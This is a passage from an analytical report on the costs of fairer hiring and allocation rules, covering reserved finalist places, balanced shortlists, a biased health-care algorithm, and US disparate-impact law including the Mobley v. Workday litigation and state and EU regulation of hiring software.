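Human managers often explore too little. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, found that managers at a large American retailer who had bad early experiences with Black workers later hired substantially fewer of them, and that the effect lasted. The same pattern appears in models where employers learn only from the people they hire.

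### A reserved place among the finalists

When evaluators undervalue a group because of bias, an employer can reserve a place for that group among the finalists. The best-known example is the National Football League's Rooney Rule, which since 2002 has required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when such a rule improves the quality of the finalists.

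In their model, a committee picks a few finalists from a large pool, with α group B applicants for each group A applicant. Both groups have the same distribution of potential, in which the share of people above a level t is t^−(1+δ). A small δ means a few people are far better than the rest. The committee judges group A correctly but divides each group B applicant's potential by β, which is greater than 1.

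The rule matters only when all the finalists come from group A. The best group B applicant then replaces the weakest finalist. The committee thought the finalist better, but because it undervalues group B, it may have been wrong. With two finalists, the rule raises their expected potential when

α^(1−d) · [1 − (c/(1+c))^d · (1 + d/(1+c))] > d / (1+c)^(1+d)

where d = δ/(1+δ) and c = α/β^(1+δ). The left side is proportional to the expected potential of the person who comes in and the right side to that of the person who drops out, counting only cases where the rule changes the list.

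The table assumes δ = 1, so doubling the level of potential leaves a quarter as many people above it. The committee recognises a share, 1/β, of a group B applicant's true potential. A reserved place helps when this share is below the value in the table.

| Group B applicants per group A applicant | Two finalists | Four finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 67% |
| 0.25 | Never helps | 49% |

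With two finalists and equal numbers of applicants from each group, the committee has to overlook nearly half of group B's potential before reserving a place for the group improves the shortlist. With four finalists, overlooking a quarter is enough, because the person displaced is only the committee's fourth choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a reserved place helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more. When group B has few applicants, its best applicant may be weaker than the finalist they replace, however biased the committee is.

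A committee that could measure its own bias could correct its scores and wouldn't need to reserve a place. The case for reserving one is that people often can't or won't make that correction. But the model assumes that the groups are equally able, so a committee can't use the model to test whether that is true.

Quotas for interviews also differ from quotas for jobs in how they affect the ranking of candidates within each group. Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, show that the best way to hire equal numbers from two groups is to add a fixed amount to the value of everyone in one group and subtract it from the value of everyone in the other. This keeps the order within each group. The best way to meet an interview quota is to act as if interviews with one group cost less, which can change that order.

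For example, suppose an interview costs 1 and a firm is considering two group B candidates. The steadier one has a 50% chance of being worth 10, the riskier one has an 8% chance of being worth 20, and each is otherwise worth nothing. The firm should interview the steadier candidate as long as it has found nobody worth more than 8, and the riskier one as long as it has found nobody worth more than 7.5, so it should interview the steadier one first. If the interview cost falls to 0.5, those thresholds rise to 9 for the steadier candidate and 13.75 for the riskier one, so the riskier one should go first. An interview quota can therefore move riskier candidates ahead of steadier ones within the group it is meant to help.

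### Balanced shortlists, unbalanced hires

Balancing a shortlist may do little to change who is hired if the person who makes the final choice looks for the same things as the person or program that drew up the list. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply, and an algorithm's top ten are seven men and three women. To balance the shortlist, the firm drops the two lowest-ranked men and adds the next two women. A manager who ranks the candidates as the algorithm did and hires the top two will choose the same people as from the original list. If the manager's ranking were unrelated to the algorithm's, half the hires would be women on average.

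Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used nearly 800,000 applications to eight American technology companies to estimate where real firms fall between these extremes. They trained one model to imitate the firms' initial screening and another to imitate the hiring managers' later decisions. The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43.

They then simulated the effect of balanced shortlists in jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. Women's share fell between the shortlist and the interview results even though the simulated managers had no bias against women. An observer who compared the shortlist with the hires could easily accuse a fair manager of discrimination.

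Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose shortlisting equal numbers of men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In simulations, this produced the highest share of women among those hired and lowered the quality of hires very little. The firms had no data on job performance, so the researchers generated it under various assumptions about how well the algorithm and the manager predict it. The result therefore shows only what could happen. The researchers also assumed that managers wouldn't change their behaviour when the shortlist changed.

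A firm also has reason to want a screen that differs from its managers' judgement, because it learns more from two equally accurate assessments when they rely on different information. Training an algorithm to copy managers loses this advantage and also weakens any effort to balance the shortlist. Requiring the same pass rate for men and women would not help at these firms either. Women already passed the first screen at a higher rate, so equal rates would have reduced their numbers.

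### Predicting the wrong thing in health care

The clearest case of a false trade-off is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health, on the reasoning that sicker people's care costs more.

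But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients whom the software selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This change would have made the software worse at predicting cost but better for a programme meant to help the sickest people. The researchers found the problem because they also had records of patients' health. An employer that predicts managers' ratings seldom has an equivalent record of how well people work.

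### Is it worth predicting at all?

For some scarce goods, providing more is an alternative to better predicting who needs them. In the Swiss unemployment data that Jain and colleagues used to test partial lotteries, 44% of people stayed out of work for at least a year. Among the quarter whom a model rated most at risk, 63% did. Suppose an office has 1,000 unemployed people and 250 places on a support programme. If it fills the places at random, it reaches about 110 people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. If it picks the 250 people the model rates most at risk, it reaches about 158. To reach that many by choosing at random, it would need about 358 places.

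The model is therefore worth about 108 extra places. If it costs more to build and run than those places would, the office should spend the money on places instead. This figure may overstate the model's value, because the people most at risk aren't always the people the programme helps most. For example, someone with a serious illness might be at high risk but gain little from a course in writing applications.

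Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compare predictions about individuals with a simpler method that uses only averages for units such as neighbourhoods, schools or hospitals. In their model, individual prediction does better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

Imagine two districts, each with 1,000 residents, 900 of whom need help. The government can afford 500 places, and a perfect system for identifying people in need would cost as much as 200 places.

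| Residents in need | Reached by choosing at random in the needier district | Reached with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in one district, 10% in the other | 400 | 300 |
| 45% in each | 225 | 300 |

When need is concentrated in one district, an address is nearly as informative as a prediction and is free. The prediction system is worth buying when need is similar in both districts, because addresses then give no information about it. With a budget of only 150 places, however, the government couldn't afford the system in either case.

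This argument applies better to training schemes or help with job searches than to jobs, since an employer has to choose individuals. But where segregation has concentrated unemployment in a few places, a government may reach more people by offering help to everyone there than by ranking residents.

### Which costs are real?

Each of these mistakes can make wider access seem to sacrifice more than it does. If a hiring rule predicts a poor target, as in the health-care case, the accuracy that a fairer rule gives up may not be worth having. An employer that tries too few unfamiliar candidates is comparing the candidates it knows with a guess about everyone else. And if the evaluator is biased, some people who seem likely to lower the quality of hires would improve it.

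At the Fortune 500 company, moving from recruiters to the exploring algorithm would save about six interviews per hire and give Black and Hispanic applicants a larger share of the remaining interviews. The exploring algorithm would still need about 0.6 more interviews per hire than the one that used only past results, at least in the short run, though what the firm learns may make up for the difference.

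Employers can also misjudge how much accuracy they would lose by widening access, because they often reject the applicants whose performance would show it. If managers undervalue Black applicants, a study that counts managers' offers as success will overstate the loss from interviewing more of them. If managers instead make offers to meet a diversity target, the study will understate the loss. Data on job performance would help in both cases, provided the same managers don't supply the ratings.

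Separate cut-offs for each group lower the average score of those hired when predictions are accurate, the target is right, groups differ on it and the number of places is fixed. A reserved place can also bring in a weaker finalist when few people from the group apply or the committee is only slightly biased. In these cases, better software can show the employer what it would give up, but the employer still has to choose between wider access and stronger candidates.

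## Who must answer for the cost under the law?

Federal law limits how employers in the United States can choose between wider access and stronger candidates. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 the courts have applied it to selection rules that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which lawyers call disparate-impact liability. An employer whose rule has this effect can still win in court by justifying the rule.

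### From Griggs to a three-step test

In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), a power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company and called such rules "built-in headwinds", even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The finding of no intent was controversial, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion in favor of narrowing the doctrine. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

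In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to bring. At a salmon cannery in Alaska, most cannery workers were non-white and most other staff were white. The Court held in Wards Cove v. Atonio that this imbalance was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the particular practice that caused it. Congress kept that requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but gave employers the burden of proving that a practice is justified. The Act also banned adjusting test scores by race.

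A case now has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

In the earlier two-group example, a cut-off of 1.0 selects 15.9% of group A and 6.7% of group B. Suppose the employer proves that its test predicts performance, but the plaintiff finds another test that predicts equally well and on which the groups differ by a quarter of a point instead of half a point. At the same cut-off, the new test selects 10.6% of group B. If the employer refuses to switch, it loses the case. Switching meets the demand to use the alternative test, even though group B's selection rate would be 0.67 of group A's, which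 still fails the four-fifths rule.

The Office of Legal Counsel interprets "equally effective" to include cost. On this reading, an employer may refuse a better test that costs $100 more per hire, even if it would spare rejected applicants $5,000 of harm. The last step therefore removes only disparities that an employer can avoid at no extra cost, whereas a planner using welfare weights would accept some loss. The ban on score adjustments also rules out separate cut-offs, which often narrow a gap with the least loss, so the plaintiff has to propose a different rule that applies to everyone.

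### How much accuracy is enough?

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule, describe three ways to justify a selection rule. An employer can show that a test samples the work, as a typing test does, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The employer can also use data to show that scores predict, or are significantly correlated with, important parts of the work. Employers using software that predicts success will usually rely on this third method.

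Statistical significance is a weak standard for anyone with a lot of data. A correlation between score and performance has to be about 0.2 to be significant with 100 workers, but only 0.02 with 10,000. At a correlation of 0.02, the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker only 50.6% of the time.

The legal scholar Gail Heriot, whom the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, reads the Guidelines as also requiring a correlation "strong enough to justify" the disparate impact, so a rule that excludes more of one group has to predict better. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that requirement. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. It would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible relation to the job, so a correlation of 0.02 would be more than enough.

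The presumption is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to prove the justification. Even the stricter reading leaves a gap, because a validation study compares scores with whatever performance measure the employer has. If supervisors underrate a group, software that accurately predicts their ratings can still pass the study.

### Disparities that build up across employers

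Because a plaintiff must identify one employer's practice, the law excludes harm that several employers cause together. Suppose that reaching a senior post takes three moves, each to a different firm, and that every firm selects group B at 85% of group A's rate. Each firm satisfies the four-fifths rule, but group B reaches the senior post at only 61% of group A's rate, and a plaintiff cannot attribute that result to any single practice.

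A flaw in shared hiring software can also be hard to detect when each employer has few applicants. For example, 40 firms might use the same model, each with 50 white and 50 Black applicants. If the model recommends 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants at each firm, the gap at any one firm has a z-score of only 1.5, so chance could explain it. Across all 40 firms, the z-score is 9.5. Pooling helps here because every firm uses the same model, whereas pooling different models hid gaps at pymetrics.

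Systemic rejection poses a more basic problem because people whom every firm rejects have no disparate-impact claim if those firms accept equal shares of every group. Federal law protects people with disabilities, such as Kyle Behm, but not people whom a shared model rejects for an irrelevant quirk.

### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from the vendor Workday, and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but allowed an amended one to proceed in July 2024. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she allowed it because a vendor can be liable as an agent of its customers. She rejected his claims of intentional discrimination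 and his argument that Workday was an employment agency.

According to Clearinghouse's history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin relied on the number of rejections and their timing. Some came outside business hours and within an hour of Mobley's application. The number alone is weak evidence. An applicant with a 1% chance at each of 100 unrelated jobs would be rejected for all of them 37% of the time, though with a 5% chance at each this falls to 0.6%. The timing suggests that software made the decisions, but not that it was biased. At that stage, Mobley only had to make a plausible allegation.

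On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants from other states can also use the law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. She also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer according to HR Dive, argue that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Workday calls the claims false and says its customers control their own hiring.

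Vendor liability matters for social costs because a vendor can correct a model for all its customers at once. An employer that loses a lawsuit may change only its own settings, leaving the flaw in place at every other firm that uses the model.

The largest part of the case concerns age. In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, which includes only people who opt in. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." More than 15,000 people have joined.

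On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. Two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it. Workday also says that plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

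The last comparison shows little, because most applications fail at any employer. Suppose a feature cuts an older applicant's chance of a job from 4% to 2% per application. Ten applications would all fail 66% of the time at employers without the feature and 82% of the time at employers with it, so many people would see no difference. Workday's point about configuration is stronger. If customers' versions differ enough, the plaintiffs have no common practice to challenge, but there is also less of a monoculture than critics suppose.

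The age claims face another obstacle, because federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees, not applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused in July 2026 to let Workday appeal that question immediately. Employers also have an easier defence under this law, since they can rely on any reasonable factor other than age. Protection is therefore weakest against age bias, which was the most consistent bias that Bone and colleagues found in the language models they tested.

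### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that a disparity should count only as a way of uncovering practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination. The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and it sets age claims aside in a footnote.

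In July, after the opinion, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, in which it had told employers to consider how discrimination by other institutions affected their own practices. In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC voted in October to rescind guidance on applicants' criminal records.

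The Uniform Guidelines are next to be rescinded. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and the rescission had reached the White House by October. The law firm Ogletree stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, since the three-step test is in the statute. But employers would lose an accepted way to prove their defence, so an employer with a sound test might find it harder to defend unless the courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's view.

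The government may also stop collecting the data that show segregation most directly. Private employers with at least 100 staff must report each year how many people of each sex and race work in each job category. In July, the EEOC (2026) voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports. It had earlier estimated that they take employers 5.2 million hours and cost $273 million a year. Commissioner Kotagal defended the collection as a basis for disparate-impact analysis, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The reports don't cover rejected applicants, but they let the government compare who holds which jobs across thousands of firms.

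### States, New York City and Europe

Some states are moving the other way. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Illinois has banned AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026. Under a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026, employers cannot cite their use of automated technology as a defense against a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but doesn't have to.

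From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also disclose the purpose and trade name of such tools, the kinds of data they use and how they assess people. The trade name could help someone rejected by ten firms find out whether all ten used the same product, which Behm discovered only eventually.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and to tell candidates about the tools. The audits compare selection rates by race and sex but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a poor result still complies. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day counted separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500, regardless of how many people it rejected.

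In December 2025, state auditors called the city's enforcement efforts up to June 2025 "ineffective", according to Mills. The city had misdirected complaints and checked published audits only superficially. It has agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Before selling it, vendors must manage its risks, examine training data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Employers who use the software must keep logs, tell applicants that it is in use and assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A ban on software that infers people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

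These duties could stop a flaw in hiring software before many employers buy it. But vendors generally assess their own products, and assess each one separately. A vendor could document a system perfectly and still sell it to every employer in a sector.

### Would employers pay the cost or fill quotas?

Defenders of disparate-impact liability think employers would otherwise ignore the harm they do to rejected applicants. The threat of a lawsuit gives an employer a reason to ask whether its test works and whether another test would exclude fewer people. This argument is especially strong for software. A vendor can build a biased model without meaning to, and its customers may not know why the model scores some applicants higher than others. If liability depended on likely intent, as the Office of Legal Counsel wants, hardly anybody would have to answer for such a model.

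Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. A company that relied on it and stopped checking its tests could still lose a lawsuit brought by a private plaintiff.

Critics reply that nearly every requirement excludes some group more than another, so employers protect themselves by balancing how many people they hire from each group. The Supreme Court warned in Wards Cove that quotas could become the "only practicable option". Critics also cite Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Court held that the city had discriminated illegally, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

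The two-group example suggests that this fear is reasonable. If a point of score is worth $10,000, separate cut-offs that just satisfy the four-fifths rule reduce output by about $280 per hire. An employer that expected lawsuits and validation studies to cost more than that would save money by quietly balancing its hires, even though this is illegal. But at $280 per hire, the lost output may be small. The more serious objection is that employers would treat individuals differently by race and conceal it.

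Critics also say that liability discourages employers from using useful tests. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" requirements for documenting that a test predicts performance. A large vendor can spread the cost of meeting them over many clients, but a small firm may go back to unstructured interviews. Without its test, the retail chain in Autor and Scarborough's study would have had the same racial mix but staff who left sooner.

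Finding out how often employers respond with better tests, hidden quotas or no tests at all requires data, but court opinions mostly contain individual examples, and employers have a strong incentive to hide illegal quotas. Simpler documentation would address part of the critics' case while keeping liability in place, since a firm can prove that a test works without meeting 34 requirements.

### What each legal instrument can reach

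| Instrument | External cost it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit against an employer | Unjustified gaps between groups at that employer | Gaps that build up across employers |
| Lawsuit against a vendor | The same gap at many customers | Shared errors unrelated to a protected group |
| Bias audit | Gaps in the categories audited, if someone acts on the result | Individuals rejected everywhere |
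| Data for researchers | Systemic rejection and segregation, by making them visible | Compensation or correction, unless others act |
| Limit on a vendor's market share | Repeated rejection by one vendor's model | Similar errors in rival models |

The more a company fears being sued, the less researchers are likely to learn from it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs because Workday's lawyers had curated the data, which brought them under attorney-client privilege. Ogletree advises employers to run such analyses through lawyers to gain the same protection. Researchers could do the pymetrics study only because the vendor chose to share its records.

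A law could instead require large vendors to give independent researchers access to anonymised records that follow applicants across employers. Access alone would not compensate anyone, and it would carry some risk to applicants' privacy, but it is the only instrument in the table that would directly show whether the same people fail everywhere. Connecticut's approach also gives companies some reason to disclose, because they must show the commission their test results to get credit for testing.

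Limits on vendor concentration would deal with shared rejection more directly. Suppose every vendor's model rejects 42% of applicants, and somebody applies to ten firms. If all ten use the same model, that person has a 42% chance of being rejected everywhere. If the firms are split evenly between two unrelated models, the chance falls to 18%, and with five models it falls to 1.3%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few alternatives, so a regulator wouldn't need to divide the market among a large number of small vendors.

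Those figures overstate the benefit if rival models share errors, and splitting up the market may deprive employers of a more accurate product. A limit on market share could also leave the shared errors in place, because five vendors with a fifth of the market each may all build their software on the same language model. A regulator would have to look at which models vendors use as well as how many customers they have.
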